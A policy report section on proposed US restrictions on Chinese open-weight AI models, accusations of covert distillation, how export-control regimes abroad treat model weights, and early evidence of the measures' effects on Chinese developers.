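### Barring models because of how developers made them

The case for barring distilled models is that a company should not profit in the United States from work it took from an American competitor. Trade law already applies this principle to goods. Under section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, the International Trade Commission can exclude imports made with stolen trade secrets, even if the theft happened abroad. But a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the commission's power covers only physical articles, not electronic transmissions. The commission therefore could not exclude a distilled model delivered electronically, even if distillation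 counted as theft of a trade secret.

A ban would also take away less of the seller's profit than a ban on ordinary goods would. If Moonshot lets small companies use the weights for free, it loses no money when the Denver start-up stops using them. It would lose more from large companies, some of which must negotiate separate agreements under new licences from Chinese developers, according to the House committees. The developers could also lose customers for their hosted services, as well as the free improvements and publicity they get from a large community of users.

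Most proposed restrictions would apply whether or not a developer used distillation, even when their supporters emphasise it. The House committees accuse Beijing of using "stolen intelligence" to catch up, but they recommend barring all models developed in China from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The Senate's Section 1651 names ten companies. The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI accused five of them of distillation, but not Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Xiaomi or 01.ai. It also accused a sixth company, StepFun, which is not on the Senate's list.

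This broader approach makes sense if the purpose is to protect military systems, because even an honestly trained model could contain a hidden flaw. It is a poor deterrent to distillation, since a Chinese developer would face the same restriction whether or not it stopped distilling American models. To change developers' behaviour, a measure would have to exempt those that could show they had trained their models without covert access to American ones. That would be difficult to verify, although developers could let outside auditors inspect their training data.

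The committees' cybersecurity examples also make a better case for defensive measures than for a ban on American use. The committees describe breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also warn that users can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model for a few thousand dollars. Barring American companies from using these models would not stop criminals from using them, and might make it harder for defenders to study them unless the ban exempted security research.

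A ban would hurt American users mainly by depriving them of cheap models they can adapt. Companies choose these models for their capability, low cost and ease of customisation, as the chairmen acknowledged in a July letter (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The Denver start-up would have to choose another model, fine-tune it again and retest its product, which the committees say can take months. If it switched to a closed American model, it might also have to send customers' contracts to an outside provider, while its competitor in Toronto could keep using Kimi.

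American open models would reduce these costs. They include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, which came out in October with 501 billion parameters. But the committees found that the United States still lacked an open-weight model that could compete at the price and performance the market demands. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights to help American developers catch up. If good American alternatives become available, a ban will be less costly but also less necessary.

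### The administration's position

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials tried four times in 2025 to restrict Chinese open models. They considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, issuing a security advisory, making American hosts liable for breaches, and using the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four attempts.

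Host liability might have been the most effective of these measures. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even at half a byte each, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A company would need at least 18 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold them. Most small companies would rather rent access from an American host, and a host that had to guarantee the model's security and pay for any breach might well stop offering it. Companies could still run smaller versions of Qwen themselves.

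The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea of a ban. David Sacks called the leading closed laboratories a duopoly and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

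By November, the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy were discussing a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' sources described it as a way to discourage reliance on the models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

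Disclosure would cost the Denver start-up little, though the company might lose customers. A notice labeled only "Chinese AI" would not distinguish a fine-tuned model on an American server from an app that sends data to China, which gives customers much more reason to worry. A better notice would include the name of the original model, who runs it and where, and whether any data leaves the United States.

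As of early December the administration had neither banned Chinese open models from private use nor required companies to disclose them.

### Senator Hawley's bill

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the broadest restriction on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment. It would also ban exports of American AI technology to China, joint research with Chinese institutions and investment in Chinese AI companies.

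The import ban would apply to the Denver start-up if it downloaded a new version of Kimi. A wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison, because the bill adopts the penalties in export control law. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a copy the start-up already had, or one it obtained from another American company. The phrase "intellectual property" could arguably cover even a Chinese research paper on training methods, which would make a First Amendment challenge much easier.

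The export ban in Hawley's bill could also apply to American developers that publish open weights, since anyone in China can download them. BIS's rules exclude published technology, but the bill does not clearly exclude it. The ban could therefore discourage developers from releasing the American open models that the House committees want companies to use instead of Chinese ones.

Hawley's bill would apply regardless of how a Chinese developer had made its model. It might limit distillation if courts treated access to an American API as an export of AI technology, but hidden accounts would be as hard to find as they are now. The Senate does not appear to have acted on the bill, which will lapse on 3 January 2027.

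## Model weights in other countries' export controls

No government outside the United States appears to have put the weights of general-purpose AI models on an export control list, and the United States removed them from its list in November 2026. Other countries control some advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and China restricts exports of several kinds of AI technology. But a developer in France, the United Kingdom or Japan can usually send its weights abroad without a licence.

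### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Most advanced economies base their dual-use lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 states. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Russia and every EU country except Cyprus. China, Israel, Singapore and Taiwan are not members.

Member states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 to replace CoCom, a stricter Cold War body, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). They meet in Vienna each year and agree by consensus on two lists, one for weapons and one for dual-use items. The arrangement has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. A new entry takes effect in a member state only when that state writes it into its own law, and members apply the same entry differently.

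The consensus rule gives Russia a veto, which has made additions to the control list much harder since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Members still agree on some additions, and The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the latest EU list includes items approved in 2025. For other items, groups of like-minded members have adopted the same controls without Russia. An article on the legal site Mondaq lists the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and Britain among the countries that adopted national controls because consensus was hard to reach.

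Weights are probably missing less because of Russia than because most members have few companies, if any, that a control on frontier weights would affect. The United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026). Most other members have more reason to worry about losing access to American models than about exporting their own.

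### Software, technology and the public domain

A model might count as "software" or "technology" under the Wassenaar lists. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, notes that technology can take the form of "models, formulae, tables". The drafters presumably meant engineering models, but the institute thinks the definition could conceivably include trained AI models.

The harder test to meet is the connection to a listed item. The lists mostly control technology only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance, and software only if it has its own entry or was specially designed or modified for a listed item. A model trained to steer a missile could meet these conditions, but a chatbot that an engineer consults while designing a missile almost certainly would not, because the missile would perform just as well if the engineer had used a textbook.

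General notes to the lists also exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning that anyone may pass it on without restriction. Under this definition, copyright alone does not take something out of the public domain, so a developer can keep the copyright in its open weights and still benefit from the exemption. As in American law, the exemption limits any control to closed models.

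### Entries that could apply to a model

The dual-use list's chapter on computers has an entry for "neural computers", but it covers hardware that can adjust the connections between its own components, not a file of weights. The same chapter covers powerful digital computers, which can include AI servers, and software specially designed to develop or produce them. A model built solely to design such computers might qualify as that kind of software.

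The encryption entries cover products that use strong encryption to keep data confidential. Encrypting a copy of the weights for storage doesn't turn the model into an encryption product, because the storage software does the encrypting. Other entries cover tools that break encryption, and these could apply to a model trained for that purpose.

The weapons list is the control list most likely to cover an AI model. If a company in Munich trained an image-recognition model on labelled pictures of tanks and built it into a drone's guidance system, the model would probably count as software specially designed for a weapon. The company would then need a licence to export it, even to countries on the EU's normal list of friendly destinations. SIPRI notes that arms makers often commission their own training data, which makes a model's purpose easier to establish. If the company instead used an unmodified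 commercial model, the drone would need a licence, but the model on its own probably would not.

### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

Wassenaar members have already tried to control software that is easy to copy and useful to both attackers and defenders. In December 2013 they added entries on "intrusion software" to their control list after reports that authoritarian governments had bought European spyware to use against dissidents.

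Under the definition, intrusion software must avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that it executes instructions from outside. Members controlled the systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They did not control the intrusion software itself, perhaps because a traveller with an infected laptop would then have been an exporter.

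Security researchers objected mainly to the control on technology. A researcher who finds a flaw in a browser often proves it by writing code that exploits it, then sends the code and an explanation to the browser's maker. If the maker is abroad, this could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher might have to wait weeks for a licence while attackers used the flaw. Companies that sell tools for testing customers' defences had a similar problem, because those tools work by breaking in.

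The EU adopted the entries at the end of 2014. In May 2015 BIS proposed an American version that would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada. The proposal received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because the new controls were difficult to comply with. BIS dropped its proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

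In December 2017 the members narrowed the entries. They replaced "operation" and "communication" with "command and control", which better describes a spyware operator's console. They also exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it, or to respond to an attack. BIS put its own version into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, and added an exception for many legitimate cybersecurity exports.

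The entries did not stop the spyware trade. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence, which it revoked in 2016. The Atlantic Council notes that some countries never joined the arrangement and others enforced the controls loosely, so companies could move there.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) already cited the controls on security tools and cryptography as a warning for AI policy. The most useful lesson concerns definitions, because an entry for models that can write working exploits would cover most good programming models, including the ones defenders use to find flaws in their own code. It would also miss open models, whose published weights would fall under the public-domain exemption. One such model, Kimi K3, scored 32 percent on a test of exploit writing, compared with 24 percent for the previous best open model, according to Woodward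 and Rogoyski.

A threshold based on training computation, like the American one, avoids the argument over purpose, but it would also apply to models with no unusual hacking ability, and someone would have to keep updating it. Wassenaar took four years to correct the intrusion software entries, and a threshold for AI models could become obsolete several times in that period.

The existing entries could still apply to some models. If a company in Stockholm fine-tuned an open model to write and deliver spyware and sold copies to a police force in the Gulf, the fine-tuned model would probably count as software specially designed to generate and deliver intrusion software. Publication of the original model would not exempt the company's private version. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking is much less likely to qualify, although SIPRI notes that countries differ in how strictly they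 interpret "specially designed".

### The European Union

The EU's dual-use regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, though national authorities issue the licences. Its control list combines Wassenaar's dual-use items with those of three other international groups. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) added a "500 series" for items outside those groups' formal agreements. According to Hogan Lovells, these included quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips.

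The newest version of the list took effect on 20 November 2026, a day after the American rule on rented chips. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from an export software company, describes an expanded entry for integrated circuits and new entries for chipmaking equipment. The Brussels Times mentions chips with one or more "digital processing units", wording similar to the American control on AI chips. None of the additions the two sources describe concerns AI models, and the list does not appear to cover chip rental.

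Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state control items that are not on the EU list for reasons of public security or human rights. Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, reports that Finland's national list covers high-performance chips such as graphics processors, which are used for most AI training. Other member states may then require licences for items on Finland's list. France could probably use Article 9 to require a licence for frontier weights before the Wassenaar Arrangement or the EU controls them.

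#### The catch-all for unlisted items

Until a government does that, weights are mainly subject to Article 4, the catch-all for unlisted items. An exporter needs authorisation if its government says that an item is or may be intended for one of three uses:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military goods that someone exported without permission

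An exporter that already knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence.

"Military end use" here covers only building an item into weapons and certain uses in making or maintaining them. If a Paris developer knew that a foreign army wanted its weights for a drone, that would count if the army's country was under an arms embargo. Wanting them only for a chatbot to summarise reports might not. It is unclear whether China is under an arms embargo for this purpose, because the EU's 1989 embargo is a political declaration and the regulation refers to embargoes imposed by more formal decisions.

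Member states can extend the catch-all to exporters who have only grounds for suspicion. Fifteen have done so, along with part of Belgium, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026). Sweden and Italy are among them, but France, Germany and the Netherlands are not. If a customer in an embargoed country gave evasive answers about military work, a developer in Stockholm would need a licence, but one in Paris might not. The Paris developer would still be unwise to ignore the evasive answers, since a prosecutor could argue that it knew about the military use.

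Another article covers unlisted surveillance technology intended for repression. It could apply to a model specially designed to search intercepted messages for dissidents, but not to an ordinary language model.

The European Commission is now evaluating the whole regulation. Its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* closed on 15 October 2026. SIPRI suggests guidance on when a model counts as "required" technology, new entries for sensitive uses such as facial recognition, and broader military end-use controls for high-risk customers. It opposes controlling every widely useful model because doing so would damage research and trade. SIPRI's approach would make military uses of AI easier to regulate but would leave most frontier weights uncontrolled.

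### Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

None of these four countries appears to list model weights or to require a licence for renting chips to foreigners. They differ in their hardware controls and in the other powers they could use to stop a transfer of weights.

| Country | Relevant hardware or chip controls | What could stop a transfer of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Powerful computers, some semiconductor technology | End-use controls, national security review of deals |
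| Netherlands | The EU list, plus a national list of chipmaking equipment | The EU catch-all |
| Japan | Powerful computers, chipmaking equipment | Catch-all for weapons-related uses |
| South Korea | Powerful computers, memory-chip technology | Catch-all, or designation as a national core technology |

The UK keeps a military list, a dual-use list and a shorter list for security and human rights (UK government, 2025). Its military end-use control has explicitly included China since 2022, so a developer in London has less doubt than one in Paris about whether such a control covers exports to China. But the UK control applies only if the government tells the exporter that it needs a licence.

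Britain's National Security and Investment Act may be more useful. It lets ministers block the acquisition of assets, including software, algorithms and trade secrets, if the deal threatens national security. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. They could use the same power if a London developer agreed to license a copy of its weights to a company in Shenzhen. They would have to review each deal, but would not have to decide in advance how powerful a model must be for its transfer to be blocked.

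The Dutch government has focused its export controls on chipmaking machines because the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography equipment. Japan similarly added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023. These controls may slow Chinese AI developers more than controls on Dutch or Japanese model weights would, since neither country has a developer at the level of OpenAI or Anthropic.

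South Korea has a separate law for technologies in which its companies lead. The government designates these as "national core technologies", and the list includes memory-chip designs. If the government helped pay for a designated technology's development, the owner needs approval to export it. If not, the owner must notify the government, which can still intervene. If frontier models were added to the list, the government could use this law to control exports of closed weights, including those of models it has subsidised.

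### Favoured allies and distillation

The 2025 American rule gave 18 partners favoured treatment but did not require them to control weights themselves, and none appears to have done so. They had little need to, because the United States claimed jurisdiction under the rule over most frontier weights trained on American-designed chips anywhere in the world.

The European response focused on chips. On the day the Biden administration announced the rule, two European commissioners objected that it would limit some EU members' access to AI chips, and said that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule also divided the EU's single market, since only ten EU countries were among the 18 favoured partners, including Ireland but not Poland. Woodward and Rogoyski also describe strong criticism from allies in the middle tier.

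The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models also aggrieved the favoured allies, because it did not exempt them at first. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison illustrates the problem of trust well but understates Europe's difficulty, because a satellite system, unlike an AI model, does not need replacing every few months.

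Allies have taken little joint action on distillation. The September advisory accusing six Chinese companies came from the NSA, CISA and FBI alone, although American agencies often publish cyber warnings with British, Canadian and Australian partners. The accusation therefore lacks an allied government's public endorsement, though this doesn't mean the partners disagreed with it.

On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. No EU country signed. The declaration covers software and knowledge whose theft or "illicit transfer" could give hostile actors a military or economic advantage. That description fits stolen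 weights well, and it could also cover distillation if the signatories agreed that the practice is illicit.

The signatories have committed to little so far. The declaration brings no immediate trade restrictions and proposes five working groups, including one on AI security, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), from the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, describes the declaration as a message to China before a summit with President Trump. Four days after Singapore signed, BIS required licences for advanced chips going there, so signing did not exempt it from chip controls.

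A joint rule on distillation would be useful because a distiller refused access in one country can open accounts in another. But a control that applies only when the supplier sends software or technology would miss distillation abroad, as US controls do.

### China's catalogue of restricted technology

China regulates technology exports through a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted technologies, which they may export with a licence. To export a restricted technology, a company needs preliminary approval from the commerce authorities before it negotiates seriously with a foreign buyer, and a licence after it signs the contract. The catalogue is separate from China's controls on dual-use items such as gallium and from its retaliation against American companies.

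In August 2020 the government added several AI technologies to the restricted part, including speech synthesis, software that marks written exams, and "personalised information push services based on data analysis" (algorithms that recommend content to users). Another entry covers AI interfaces, including speech recognition and "interactive understanding". A Chinese official could argue that this phrase covers a modern chatbot, but the drafters wrote it more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

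The timing suggested that Beijing's more immediate purpose was to influence the sale of TikTok's American business, which President Trump was trying to force on the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance. The recommendation algorithm was the most valuable part of that business. ByteDance said it would comply with the new rules, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. When the two governments reached an arrangement in September 2025, a Chinese regulator said it included licensing the algorithm. The catalogue had therefore helped Beijing bargain over the terms without formally refusing a licence.

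Beijing went further with Manus, a maker of AI agents that began in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The following month the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. In April 2026 China's economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. The agency used its power to review foreign investment rather than the catalogue, but the effect was similar, since Beijing could still stop a foreign buyer from acquiring the technology of a company that had moved its headquarters to Singapore.

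Chinese developers have nevertheless published some of the world's best open weights, apparently without needing export licences. The catalogue system is designed for sales, investments and cooperation between companies, so it is poorly suited to free public downloads. The government may also welcome the influence that open models bring. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could change its policy, a risk for countries that treat these models as insurance against American restrictions. The government could stop developers from publishing new models, but people abroad would keep the ones they already had.

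### What foreign developers may do that Americans may not

Foreign developers have a little more freedom than American ones, mostly in their choice of customers. An American and a French developer can both usually send closed weights to a cloud company in India. If the customer is Zhipu, which is on the American Entity List, the American developer needs a licence, but the French developer generally does not, provided it made its model in France without building on American closed weights and has no reason to expect a weapons-related use. Cuba is another example, because the United States restricts most exports there and the EU has no comparable embargo.

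The 2025 weights control would have narrowed the difference, because it also covered closed frontier models that foreign developers trained on American-designed chips. A French developer that ignored the control would have broken no French law, but would have risked American penalties and the loss of its future chip supply.

Today the bigger difference is how quickly a government can intervene. Lutnick stopped Anthropic with a letter that cited broad national security powers. French officials can tell a developer that it needs a licence under the EU catch-all, but only for the listed weapons-related uses. They would have to adopt a national measure before imposing a general restriction. A developer in London or Tokyo is also unlikely to lose all its foreign customers in one evening under current export law.

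Few foreign developers are likely to make much use of this freedom. Most of them rely on Nvidia's chips and many on American cloud companies, and BIS could put a developer on the Entity List for supplying a Chinese military laboratory even if the developer's own government did not object. A developer that only wants its model to be available everywhere can publish the weights, which usually requires no licence in Europe, Japan, South Korea or the United States.

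## What the measures have done so far

Most American measures have had little chance to change anything. BIS never enforced the control on model weights, the order on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and no department has punished a company for distillation. The control on rented chips took effect only on 19 November 2026. By early December suppliers, lenders and data centres had begun to react to it, but Chinese developers had not had time to train a major model under it.

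How much measures against distillation can achieve also depends on how much a developer gains from distilling a stronger model. If developers gain little, even blocking distillation completely would barely slow Chinese developers down.

### How much a developer gains

Researchers can measure the gain from distillation directly on small models. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned one version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on reasoning written by three American models, and another version only on questions and answers. It tested both on school word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

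| Training data | GSM8K score | MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The American models' reasoning accounted for nearly all of the student's improvement on the school problems, but it added between one and five points on the competition problems, where most of the improvement came without it. Before tuning, the student scored below 1 percent on the school problems, which suggests that it often failed to format its answers properly, so part of the gain may reflect better formatting rather than better mathematics.

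*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates how much computing power distillation saves. It uses several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Ordinary training would have needed several times as much computing power to reach the same scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and at least a hundred times as much on MATH.

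The smallest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 percent on MATH, not far below R1's 97.3 percent. On GPQA, where each question has four options and guessing would score about 25 percent, it scored 33.8 percent against R1's 71.5 percent. Such a large difference between the two tests is a reason not to rely on either.

Epoch AI also looked for evidence across a wider range of tasks. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

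Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broad, near-frontier ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The tenfold figure matters because Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. If the saving were fourfold, a developer with 10% of Anthropic's computing power could perform as if it had 40%.

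Alibaba reported a bigger saving from distilling its own large Qwen3 model into smaller ones. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), distillation took about a tenth of the chip time that reinforcement learning would have needed and gave better results. Distillation can give the smaller model feedback on every token it generates, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt. But Alibaba could see the probability its large model assigned to each possible next token, while a company that queries Claude sees only the text, so covert distillation probably saves less.

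### Does distillation explain China's progress?

The House Select Committee on the CCP took the strongest position in its April report, writing that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without imported chipmaking equipment, imported memory, American chips rented abroad and capabilities stolen from American models. The committee did not estimate how much distillation alone contributes.

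CNAS argues that it would be a remarkable mistake for Chinese AI companies to run distillation campaigns if distillation did not help them, because they compete in one of China's most cutthroat markets. It also notes that China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is relatively undeveloped, which suggests that developers get such data from American models instead.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a post by a researcher at the American developer Zyphra, gives another explanation for that. China has plenty of experts who could write the data, but distillation is far cheaper and easier than organising them. On this view, a Chinese developer that lost access to American models could hire the experts instead, at higher cost and with some delay.

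The same post says developers use distilled answers mostly to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the largest gains in ability. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, largely agrees. He thinks distilled answers help most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, and that even then they are only the first step in a long process. He also says the strongest model is often not the best teacher. If so, blocking access to the newest models may achieve less than their developers hope.

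CNAS says distillation would remain important if developers used a stronger American model to grade the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that Chinese developers do much of this with the best models, because it would cost too much and the grading is unreliable. He also thinks Fable 5 probably had no influence on Z.AI's GLM-5.2 or, despite the White House's accusation, on Kimi K3.

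The White House conceded in its April 2026 memorandum that covertly distilled models lack the original's full performance and only appear comparable "on select benchmarks". If that is right, distillation explains less of China's progress than the test scores suggest. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that the memorandum's claim was true until a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and gives the hacking skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

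A company that learns from its rivals should also need fewer experiments, and so use a larger share of its computing power for final training runs. Epoch AI tested this using spending figures that MiniMax and Z.AI published before going public. MiniMax's figures fit this pattern but Z.AI's did not, so the test was inconclusive.

A several-fold saving from distillation seems the best current estimate. That would easily justify the cost of 24,000 false accounts, but a developer would still have to do most of the work with its own engineers and chips. The saving also means that blocking distillation and restricting chips should reinforce each other, because a developer that can no longer distill needs more computing power to make the same progress.

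### Late models at Z.AI and Moonshot

The best evidence so far that the measures are having an effect is a Reuters story of 26 November, reprinted in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. Two people familiar with the matter said it was behind schedule, and one blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The same person said the new chip restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

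Moonshot normally makes a major release about every six months. Reuters' sources said Moonshot expected that interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. This would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

This account comes entirely from unnamed sources. They may prefer to blame Washington or Anthropic for a company's late product, and a model with about 3 trillion parameters can be late for many ordinary reasons. Still, the account is plausible because it fits Anthropic's claim that its safeguards sharply reduced the reasoning that distillers could collect.

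Trade law probably caused little of the delay that had already happened. The November rule was only a week old, and the safeguards that Reuters' source blamed came from American companies. The rule's effect is still a forecast, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule does not impose. A data centre can still rent Moonshot the equivalent of 757 H100s without a licence if it has no other Chinese tenants, and BIS may license more.

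According to Constantin, Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. Leaving protection to individual companies lets a distiller switch to whichever good model is easiest to query. If Anthropic's figures are right, public accusations did not deter Moonshot. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to the company in February and more than 23 million in September, though the two counts may cover different periods.

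Moonshot is trying harder to rent chips in Europe, where large contracts need the same American licence as in Malaysia. It also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI is less exposed to the controls because it has its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips and is partly open. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

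### The gap between Chinese and American models

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. On a radio.dk podcast recorded after Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo, Lambert put the best Chinese models four to six months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure.

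Nobody knows how large the gap between American and Chinese AI would have been without export controls, so neither its existence nor its small size shows whether the controls work. American developers can also widen the gap by spending more, whatever happens in China. Well before BIS restricted rented chips, Tang Jie of Z.AI said the gap might be growing.

A single release can also change the figure a great deal. Suppose an American developer releases a model in January, and the first Chinese model to match it comes out in June. If the best Chinese model until then matched an American one from the previous July, the gap falls from eleven months to five in a day, with no change in policy or in anyone's supply of chips.

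scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that such figures usually look backward. They show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now, rather than how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's best. The November rule could therefore slow Chinese developers for months before the usual measures showed it, because models that come out this winter may have done most of their training before the rule.

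The gap also varies by subject. CNAS notes that Chinese models do better on science and programming tests than on tests of abstract reasoning. Their developers may have distilled the skills that are easiest to extract, or they may have put their limited resources into the skills customers pay for.

Comparing Chinese developers with each other would be more informative than tracking the national gap. Moonshot relies heavily on chips abroad, while Z.AI has begun to use its own data centre. If Moonshot's releases slow down in 2027 and Z.AI's do not, that would be evidence that the rental control is working, although the two companies differ in other ways too.

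### What the November rule has cost

The commercial effects appeared much faster. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators have delayed or cancelled since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The firm also reports that Nvidia told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis's own article, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), describes suppliers and capital markets as "putting the brakes on anything related to China".

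The $12.58 billion overstates the loss. Some of the business may only be delayed, and American or Malaysian customers may take the chips instead. Some may be business that BIS wanted to stop, in which case the figure partly measures the rule's success. The Megaspeed scandal, and the company's blacklisting four days after the rule, probably also frightened some lenders.

Individual projects can be very large. According to the House committee, ByteDance was reportedly using about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. At a TPP of 36,000 each, those chips come to

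36,000 × 36,000 ≈ 1.3 billion

or 108 times the amount that needs no licence. ByteDance might keep some of them under the exemption for recommendation software, but Aolani would need a licence to let it train large language models on all of them.

Data centre operators had built capacity for Chinese developers while it was legal to serve them. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal account of how giant Malaysian data centres became a key source of computing power for these developers. He argues that Washington had largely chosen this system. Asian data centres are now approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, The Business Times reports. An index of rental prices for Nvidia's B300 fell by 7 percent from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, but this is a modest fall, and newer chips normally push such prices down anyway.

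Compliance costs, such as those of checking who owns each tenant and applying for licences, are harder to estimate. If Nvidia has halted shipments to whole countries, it has gone further than the rule requires, since exporters can still apply for licences and American-owned data centres are mostly exempt. Halting all shipments may be safer for a supplier until it understands the rule, but it delays servers for a Malaysian university as well as for Moonshot.

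### Chinese chips

Critics of export controls have long warned that they encourage China to make its own chips. Moonshot's plan to approach Chinese chipmakers and Z.AI's new data centre are consistent with this. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says DeepSeek optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. American officials say DeepSeek still trained it on smuggled Nvidia chips.

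Chinese chipmakers may not be able to meet the demand for their chips. The House committee cites an official American estimate that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, the best of them comparable to Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Chinese chipmakers bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from 25 percent in 2024, but that increase came before the November rule. Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency since at least 2015, so the rule may speed up a policy that China would have followed anyway.

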